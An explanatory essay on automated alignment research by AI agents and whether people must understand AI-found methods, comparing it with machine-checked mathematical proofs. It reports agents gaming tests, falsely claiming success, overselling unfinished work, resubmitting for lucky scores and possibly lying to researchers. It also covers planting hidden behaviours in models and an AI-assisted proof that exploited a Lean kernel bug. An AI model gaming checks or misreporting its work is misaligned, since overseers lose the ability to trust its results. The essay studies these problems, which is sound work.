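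The last trial was the closest to the plan to have today's models align tomorrow's. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some alignment-related training, but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, and it tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the comparison favors Sonnet 5's solution because Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same audit score.

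### How far the mini-papers take a reader

A careful reader of a mini-paper reaches grade 2. Monitors handle much of grade 3, because a person could hardly read 1,601 mini-papers and their code. As a result, another copy of Claude has often checked the steps.

The motivation section is an attempt at grade 4. For deception, the best method for a two-billion-parameter model closed 82% of the gap. It records the model's answers to neutral questions, then trains it to give the same answers under pressure, for instance when the user offers a tip for a more welcome reply. Some examples also contain a planted falsehood, such as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, which the model learns to correct. Matching examples contain a true statement in the same wording, which it learns to affirm. According to the mini-paper, the two kinds of example differ only in whether the statement is true,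 so the model has to respond to truth rather than contradict everything.

This is a clear argument, and a specialist would recognise most of it. The best human proposal for fixing the same failure also trained the model towards its own honest answers. But the planted facts come from lists of only 50, so the model might instead have learned which particular statements to correct. Its gains on new tests are evidence against that explanation, but they don't show that the matched pairs caused the improvement. The recipe mixes six kinds of example, and any of them might have caused it.

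Chen and colleagues went further with sycophancy. They reran the search with some ingredients forbidden and compared the best scores:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of example answers, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Imitation, with any data the agents could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus a term for matching the probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
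| No restriction on the method | 26.4% |

The big improvement comes in the third row, where the model learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself assigns to each next piece of text, as well as imitating finished answers. The unrestricted winner did better still by first pushing the copy's internal activity away from sycophancy, so that the model had a better copy to match. An engineer who knows this can predict that changing the data alone will help little. But the evidence is one run per row, all on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, and it doesn't explain why matching probabilities works so much better than imitating answers.

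The Opus 4.8 trial leaves a bigger gap in understanding. The winning data set has only about 2,400 examples, which one person could read, so grade 3 is feasible. But the examples came from simple templates and public data, and Anthropic estimates that they were roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The checkpoint's early training may have already brought it close to the desired behaviour, so that it needed little more training, or the data may have taught the model to do well in conversations that resemble the audit. These explanations predict different behaviour after release, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

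They found a similar puzzle when they audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, so the audit detected no further gain between the middle and the top. They offer three possible reasons, including a limit on how much safe behaviour such small models can learn, but say they haven't run the experiments that would tell them which is right. Bowkis and colleagues call for research into models' inner workings that could explain why training generalises as it does.

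### Other automated runs

Wen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues wrote about runs they had prepared carefully. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by the alignment team at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes trying to make sense of such a run afterwards. Four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. After the first run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused, but the logs showed that one had sent more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping for a lucky score.

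In the second run, the agents found a way to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that it survives random further training. The team judged this the most successful run by far, but struggled to verify the work because the agents' descriptions became harder to follow as the run went on. For example, an agent wrote that one late submission "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". One researcher also dismissed the rerun of a third task entirely, and missed that an agent had stopped chasing points after a restart and begun analysing real data.

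Chen's agents start every attempt in a fresh session and must write a mini-paper before training, which may be why their write-ups stay readable. Researchers at Arcadia Impact misread two runs at first. They discovered this only by analysing the logs and asking copies of the agents from partway through a run what the agents were trying to do. The researchers warn that an agent could lie when asked.

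AI might also help supply the missing explanations. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Across 20 tasks, the agents came close to an expert at finding features that respond to a given concept and not to similar ones, but lagged well behind at using features to change what the model writes. The second skill matters more for grade 4, because a feature that merely accompanies honest answers doesn't explain them.

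*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) found that people still played a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. Chen and colleagues had found no benefit from starting their agents on human ideas, but people had already chosen the benchmarks those agents were trying to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* also trains agents to communicate better, partly by having them practise on simulated humans. Wen and colleagues had suggested something similar for when agents' ideas become hard to check. But an agent trained this way may learn to write what the simulated reader finds clear, so someone still has to test whether real readers can predict what the agent's method will do.

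## Why ask for understanding if a method passes its tests?

The agents' methods in Anthropic's two experiments passed most of the tests people set them, and nobody can explain why several of those methods work. A reader could reasonably ask what an explanation would add. Bowkis and colleagues give the fullest answer, starting with what an alignment test measures.

Because nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, researchers measure proxies, which are observable things they hope will go along with the property they care about. If a model answers 500 honesty questions truthfully, someone still has to judge what that implies about how it would behave with control of a company's servers, and another 500 questions won't make that judgement much easier.

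Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements, but they usually discover their mistakes. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned this idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues attribute such corrections to repeated testing, which they note works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test is deployment. If an assessment is too optimistic, a laboratory could release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

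This is true of only part of alignment. If a method for reducing flattery fails after release, users will complain and the developer can retrain the model. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the AI-risk pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first try that matters, but argued that they can learn from experiments before then. Carlsmith similarly regards much alignment research as ordinary empirical science, in which researchers form a hypothesis about a model, test it and revise it. They also have better access to their subject than neuroscientists have to the brain, and their experiments run at computer speed.

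But Carlsmith also points out that errors are more serious in safety work. If a mistake in research on making AI more capable ruins a training run, the team can try again, but a mistake in a safety case, the argument that a model is safe to use, may leave no second chance. So the reason to require understanding is strongest when people use results from models they can safely test to draw conclusions about one they can't.

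### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes as well, so the argument needs a reason to treat AI research differently. Bowkis and colleagues give five.

Optimisation pressure can make an AI's mistakes harder to notice. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose reviewers always catch arithmetic slips but rarely notice a missing control group. After enough training, the AI's papers will have perfect arithmetic but still lack control groups, and they will look more trustworthy than before. Current models already do things that earn approval without doing the work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People still catch many such errors fairly easily.

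AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test work out what is being tested. Models can also guess who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may recognize a test from details that no reviewer would check.

AI researchers that are copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, because they have the same weights and training. A hundred people from different universities will have somewhat different ones. If the reward model that graded the copies favoured tidy results, all hundred copies will tend to favour them too.

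The problem gets worse because agents can write more papers than anyone has time to read. Groups of papers can also depend on one another in ways a reviewer would miss by comparing them two at a time. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick the ten most important papers, but then they would be relying on its judgement of which ones matter.

Finally, a safety argument may rest on concepts that people don't have, just as a training recipe may. For example, an AI might conclude that a model is safe because it resembles thousands of earlier models in a way that only the AI can recognise. A human reviewer couldn't find an error in such an argument.

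These are plausible reasons, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much harder AI errors are to catch. They propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The five reasons also don't all support a rule that people must understand each method. For example, a colleague could fix the file name without understanding the method. And if an argument is beyond human understanding, the rule would reject it whether or not it was correct.

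### Ten tests with one blind spot

The case against relying on test results alone is clearest when the tests have something in common. The numbers here are invented. Ten tests look for the same flaw in a method, and each misses it 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case they all miss the flaw. Each test still misses it 30% of the time overall if it misses 22.2% of the time when there is no shared blind spot, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.222 ≈ 0.3. The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then

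0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

| Number of tests | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00003% |

No one could tell these two cases apart by looking at the tests one at a time. If the tests may share a blind spot, further tests of the same kind add almost nothing after about the third.

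Suppose a safety assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the method has the flaw, and that a sound method always passes. After ten passes, the assessor will put the chance of a flaw at about 1.5 in a million if they treat the tests as independent, but at about 2.4%, more than 16,000 times higher, if they allow for the possible blind spot.

Bowkis and colleagues give as an example of such an assumption the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that a chatbot's behaviour comes from a character it has learned to play. If ten papers conclude that a new model isn't scheming but all rely on this theory, an error in the theory could make all ten wrong. Similarly, if the next model gains the ability to influence its own training, every earlier result that ruled this out becomes doubtful at once.

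An explanation can help because it suggests a different kind of test. Take the invented method from earlier that trains coding agents to report their own failures. Suppose all ten tests use failed tasks and check whether the report mentions the failure. A model that has only learned to list everything that might have gone wrong will do well on all ten, and on an eleventh of the same kind. Someone who suspects that long reports explain the good scores will try the model on tasks that succeeded, where there is no failure to report. If this new test catches the flaw 70% of the time even when the other ten miss it, the chance of missing the flaw falls from 10% to 3%.

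Someone who noticed that every test used a failed task could have had the same idea without knowing anything about the training. Understanding the tests takes less work than understanding the method, and it is good practice, as is asking several teams to design tests separately. But two tests can look very different and still share the assumption that matters. To choose a test that doesn't share it, people need some idea of how the method could be succeeding for a bad reason.

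Understanding won't help if the experts make the same assumption the tests rely on. Bowkis and colleagues list the shared biases of human reviewers as one source of correlation. If the people who wrote the ten tests also judge the explanation, the 10% may not fall at all.

### Reading the code

Much of an automated researcher's output is code, and some developers no longer read all the code that AI writes for them. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described stages of automation in which people stop reviewing code and instead work out what information the model was missing. He put Anthropic at the third stage and himself at the fourth. Skipping review relies on mistakes eventually showing up in the results, where people can correct them.

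People tend to check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose a bug in the scoring code distorts the performance gap recovered, the measure in Anthropic's April experiment. Somebody will probably investigate if the bug makes a promising method look bad, but the team has less reason to look if it makes a weak method look good. Ordinary software tests may miss the bug too, because they check that data moves through the program, not that the score measures what it should. Over many rounds, this process corrects more of the false negatives than the false positives. False positives are the more dangerous error in safety research, since they can lead to the release of an unsafe model.

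Whether an experiment's code carries out the plan can also be a fuzzy question. Coding competitions have automatic checkers that decide whether an answer is right. Experiments usually don't, and their written plans rarely cover everything, such as what to do if one category has far fewer examples than the others.

People cannot safely rely on an agent's account of its work instead of reading the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found overselling, such as declaring unfinished tasks done, in 34.7% of transcripts from the SWE-chat collection and 5.7% of internal transcripts from the research group Transluce. Both figures are rough because an AI judge classified the transcripts and people spot-checked its work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate on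 review.

SpecBench, a benchmark for this problem, measures the gap between an agent's success on the tests used to validate its program and its success on held-out tests. At the 90th percentile, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Letting agents search for longer generally didn't reduce the cheating. Newer models tend to cheat less on a given benchmark. Anthropic's Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible problems, compared with 45% for earlier Opus models. But people also give newer models longer and harder tasks.

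All this supports grade 3, checking each step, more than grade 4, knowing why a method works. No one can read a training program and predict how the trained model will behave. Some of the evidence supports better checks as much as understanding. For example, Anthropic's April agents had to send predictions to a remote server for scoring, so they couldn't simply report a good score. A bug in the server's scoring code would still give every method a wrong score, so a team that can't read everything should read that code first.

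### Can people check what they could not have made?

These disputes depend partly on how hard it is to check someone else's work. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano rejected the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research, writing that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei notes that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build but little time to check.

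The alignment researcher John Wentworth takes the opposite view in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). It opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible, and another expert might have handed over something that only looked right. Trial and error, which people often suggest for such problems, doesn't help a client who can't tell that anything has gone wrong.

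In Wentworth's AI example, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague with tools for reading the model's internal activity reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive them, so they can trust its answer. The colleague is right, but that doesn't make the answer trustworthy, because the text that usually follows such a question may have nothing to do with what the plan would cause. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this.

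In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth compares handing alignment work over to AI with buying household goods. He writes that if he thoroughly researched an object in his home, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen can seem fine until an awkward angle makes his neck sore hours later. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice, and he expects alignment work that people hand over to AI to have similar flaws.

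Readers objected that checking whether a chair is comfortable is much easier than building one. Wentworth accepts that many properties are easy to check, but claims that a single property that is hard to check and necessary for survival is enough to block the plan. Christiano's comparison shows that AI labour can be useful, since people can sort good ideas from bad ones with less effort than it takes to come up with them. But checking a method could take a hundredth of the effort of inventing it and still miss the one flaw that matters. For example, hardly anyone who can see that a website displays photographs can also tell whether it leaks passwords.

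People also take the idea that checking is easier than solving from computer science, which has a class of problems called NP. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that NP consists, roughly, of the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. We can therefore learn little from NP about problems outside it. Deciding whether a model is safe isn't yet a problem of this kind, because nobody has written down exactly what a solution would have to satisfy.

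One reader replied to Wentworth's 2023 essay that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. Otherwise, the reader argued, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong answer. This is a good argument for letting AI systems do the inventing. It also makes the demand for understanding look easier to meet, since people would only have to follow the solution.

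Wentworth mostly wants people to understand the problem. He wants them to know what questions to ask and which failures to look for, and he thinks partial knowledge is much better than none. In his example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to notice the mistake. This knowledge helps people judge every method, whereas an explanation of one method may be of little use for the next.

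Understanding matters most for conceptual research, where there is no experiment to settle the question. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* illustrates the worry with the confusion in 2021 over whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right about how fast AI would take off. An AI might make points as reasonable as theirs and leave its readers just as unsure.

### When the explanation is wrong

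The aether also illustrates a weakness in the case for understanding. Physicists had a theory of how light travelled that made sense to them, but it was wrong, and it took an experiment to show this. Today's alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, as Carlsmith notes, so whether a method counts as understood may depend heavily on which people a laboratory asks.

The AI that found a method may also give a convincing but wrong explanation of it, because training on human approval can favour convincing explanations just as it favours convincing results. Bowkis and colleagues mention false mathematical proofs by AI models that looked compelling. A team that has read a clear explanation of why a method works may feel less need to test it. Requiring understanding would then leave the team less safe than requiring it to run every test.

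An explanation is more useful if it predicts something people can measure before they rely on the method. The explanation for the failure on Claude Sonnet 4 would have done this if anyone had offered it in advance. If an explanation makes no such prediction, the team can't find out that it is wrong.

Carlsmith suggests testing how well people can judge arguments of this kind by planting subtle mistakes in conceptual work, finding people who miss them, and seeing whether AI help makes those people better at spotting them. A laboratory could do the same with explanations of training methods, without telling its reviewers which ones contain a mistake. If the reviewers approve the faulty explanations about as often as the sound ones, their approval of a new method is not evidence that it works.

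## Have mathematicians accepted proofs that no one can follow?

Mathematicians have faced a version of this problem since 1976, when a computer did the part of the four color theorem's proof that was too long to do by hand. Unlike alignment researchers, they can state a claim exactly and have a machine check every step of its proof. Their reactions to computer proofs therefore show what people still want from an explanation once they are confident that a result is correct.

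### Two proofs that needed a computer

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They listed nearly 2,000 local arrangements of regions and argued, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then ran for more than 1,000 hours to show that none of them can occur in such a map, so no such map exists.

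The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), though he did not claim that the theorem was false. Mathematicians can normally survey a proof, meaning they can read it from beginning to end and be convinced by it, but nobody could survey the computer's part of this one. Trusting that part was more like trusting an experiment. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem was also accepting a new idea of what a proof is.

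Other people worried about ordinary mistakes. In the 1990s, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof, gave up, and built a simpler one with 633 arrangements. As far as they knew, nobody had fully checked even the part Appel and Haken did by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier, working partly with Benjamin Werner, settled the question of correctness by formalizing the newer proof in Coq, a proof assistant. Readers no longer had to trust programs written for map colouring, only the small kernel that Coq uses for every proof. Tymoczko's objection still applies, since nobody can survey Gonthier's proof either, but mathematicians use the theorem without reservation.

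The dispute over the Kepler conjecture was about how sure a referee has to be. Kepler claimed in 1611 that no packing of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof with Samuel Ferguson in 1998 that combined a long written argument with a great many computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and then said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. They had found no serious error, but they could not check all the calculations. In January 2003 Hales started the Flyspeck project to put the whole proof into a form that proof assistants could check, and he and his collaborators finished in August 2014.

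In both cases, experts could explain the plan of the proof and why it would work if the calculations were right. They had much of grade 4 (the reason it works) but lacked grade 3 (each step checked) until proof assistants checked the steps. Several of the AI proofs of 2026 have the opposite problem, because their steps have been checked but experts understand little of why they work.

### How Lean checks a proof

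In the 1920s, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier lines, "A" and "if A, then B". Checking such a list takes no insight, because the checker only has to match each line to an axiom or find the two earlier lines it follows from. Mathematicians do not write proofs this way, and Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article in this format.

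Lean, now the most widely used proof assistant in mathematics, fills in the missing steps. A person or an AI writes a precise statement in Lean's language, built from definitions such as "prime number", and then a proof. The proof can be brief, because it can include commands that tell Lean to work out routine steps. A large program called the elaborator expands the proof into a full argument in a minimal logical language, and a much smaller program called the kernel checks each step. Mistakes in the elaborator shouldn't matter, because the kernel rejects a bad argument wherever it came from.

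Axioms are the statements a proof may assume. Lean has three standard axioms, and it can list the ones any theorem depends on. An author can mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which then appears in the list as an extra axiom. A reader can therefore check in seconds, without reading the proof, whether a theorem depends on any nonstandard axiom.

These checks were designed mainly for honest users. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to trick the system or the reader. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for them. It also warns that Lean can check whether a statement has been proved, but not whether the statement means what its author intended.

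### Buzzard's four questions

In November 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, posed four questions on his blog for judging the claim that a machine has checked an AI's proof (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

A Lean statement can differ from the informal one it is meant to express. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will still compile it, because a statement does not have to be true to compile, but it will reject any attempted proof.

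Someone would notice this slip quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author tries to exclude zero but accidentally requires a to be both greater than 0 and less than 1. No natural number satisfies this, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

A person can read two lines and notice such a slip, but some statements are much longer. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which human experts check carefully. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone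 who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correctly formalized is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in an isolated environment because AI-written code could in principle delete his files.

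A library might contain a theorem with the right name but prove a different statement, because a definition was changed somewhere in its thousands of files. To rule this out, people write a separate file that contains the intended statement and imports only trusted definitions. A program called `comparator` then checks that the library proves that exact statement.

**Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** This had happened less than four months earlier, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on July 25. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains why it was invalid. When the kernel processed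 certain complicated definitions, it dropped some parts without checking them, and a proof could hide a logical error there. Kiran Gopinathan turned the disproof into a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so until the developers fixed the bug, an attacker could have "proved" anything.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developers had just fixed. The part that Lean's kernel skipped contained an expression that the old version of nanoda would accept. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

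People use several kernels because an accidental mistake in a proof is unlikely to hit a bug in all of them. This protects less against an AI that keeps searching until its proof passes, since the search can end at a rare invalid proof that two kernels both accept. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because it copied the official kernel's method of handling these definitions.

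The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. An AI system from OpenAI that specialises in cybersecurity then found more bugs in the official kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote both con-leche and its proof, under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still contain bugs, so Breitner also had AI translate it into Rust, producing a kernel called con-ron.

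### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to almost all complex numbers s. It equals zero at the negative even integers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would mean that the primes stay about as close as possible to their expected distribution. His conjecture is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

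On November 20, 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a four-page announcement and 175,187 Lean files. He had worked on the problem with Claude for months. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, only one of the files contained any comments. Alpöge also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many people took this literally, and according to Business Standard, he apologised three days later, saying that it had been a joke and that he had not wanted to attach "any slop writeup" to such a problem. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage".

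The day after the announcement, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They went through Buzzard's questions in order:

| Question | What the checkers did |
| --- | --- |
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Used the definition that Mathlib already contained, which fits on one line and which experts had vetted |
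| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it, and all got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared it with a clean file that imports only Mathlib |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? | Ran the exported proof through the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by third parties |

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems needed. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed, and he published his scripts so that others can rerun them. Xataka reports that Andrew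 Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the proof separately, put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

This is very strong evidence, partly because the statement is so short. Hardly anyone has read any of the 17 million lines, but number theorists have carefully read the line that says what they prove. Mathematicians cannot yet say they have read the 5,600 lines behind Axiom's classification as carefully, and it is unclear whether anyone could write a statement about AI alignment that is nearly as short.

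On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted another claimed proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The reported problems may be fixable, but after a day, mathematicians had much better grounds for trusting the proof they couldn't read than Masullo's, which they could.

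Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute can award a prize only if a suitable refereed outlet has published the solution, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. To judge acceptance, the institute may consider the papers, books and conferences that discuss the solution and the awards it has won. A special committee of at least three people then examines the solution. So even if a journal had published Alpöge's proof in December 2026, he could not have received the prize before December 2028.

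The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for the Millennium Prize never mention understanding, but the institute now reads them as requiring it. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (December 4, 2026) called the formal verification historic and said that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It explained that the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award the prize, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

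### What people have explained since

Two weeks after the announcement, people had an outline of the argument, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides into three parts. In the first, methods from several areas of number theory give a limit on how far a certain weighted count of primes can rise above its expected value over long stretches of numbers. In the second, a zero with real part greater than ½ would push the count over that limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. In the third, the symmetry of the zeta function gives any zero to the left of the line where the real part is ½ a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

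A mathematician who knows the subject could follow the second and third parts, but the first is hard. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it reduces the crucial limit to 13 numbered hypotheses without proving any of them outright. Kernels have accepted the whole argument, so the gap can certainly be filled, but there is still no human-readable account of how to fill it.

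The proof has become much shorter. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Outside volunteers had found that only 6.6% of the original was the final argument. The rest built tools for it, many of them from established theory that no one had yet written in Lean. The volunteers' automatic tools could remove only about 8% of the code. Sernau had more success by expanding the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplifying it and grouping it into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Rubinstein checked the short version the next day, and all six kernels accepted it.

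People were thus able to change the proof drastically without fully understanding it, because a kernel would have rejected any change that broke it. But Claude wrote all the new code and documentation, and no mathematician had read the proof through when it was released. Two longer write-ups in ordinary mathematical language followed, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did much of the work on both and that nobody independent had reviewed either in full.

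An earlier case suggests that a readable account may eventually be much shorter than this. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. Within a few weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had reduced the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Few other results may shrink that much, but this case shows that a proof can be long simply because its author was not trying to be brief.

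### When the paper and the code are different

A readable write-up helps only if it explains the proof that the kernel checked. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, consisting of a paper and a Lean proof. The problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper.

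This probably does not mean the result is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, believes the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who spends months on the paper may understand an argument that no machine has checked, without learning how the checked proof works. The long AI-written accounts of the Riemann proof carry the same risk until someone compares them with the code.

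The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October raise a simpler problem. Only around 45% came with any Lean code. Among the 290 theorems that had some, Buzzard found about 38 cases where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and seems to have released whatever formal proofs it had finished, but readers could easily assume that the Lean code accompanying a paper proves its main result.

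OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That is what one would expect if formal checking works, though three cases are too few to tell us much about the other papers without code. Buzzard has no reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but many have not been tested yet.

OpenAI handled its claim about Yang–Mills theory differently. In late October, it announced a proof that the theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. But OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. They said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting that month complained that such secrecy increases the risk of needless errors.

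### What mathematicians have gained and lost

The grades that people have reached differ between these cases, as do the checks that machines have done:

| Case | What machines have checked | What people understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four-colour theorem | Every step, since 2005 | Why the method works (grade 4), though not each individual arrangement |
| Kepler conjecture | Every step, since 2014 | The plan of the argument (grade 4), though not every calculation |
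| Riemann hypothesis | Every step, within about a day | The statement (grade 1) and how to repeat the build (grade 2), plus an outline of the reason (part of grade 4) |
| Navier–Stokes problem | A Lean proof | The statement (grade 1); studying the paper may give grade 4 for a different proof |
| OpenAI papers without Lean code | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | The claims (grade 1), except where an expert has worked through the paper |

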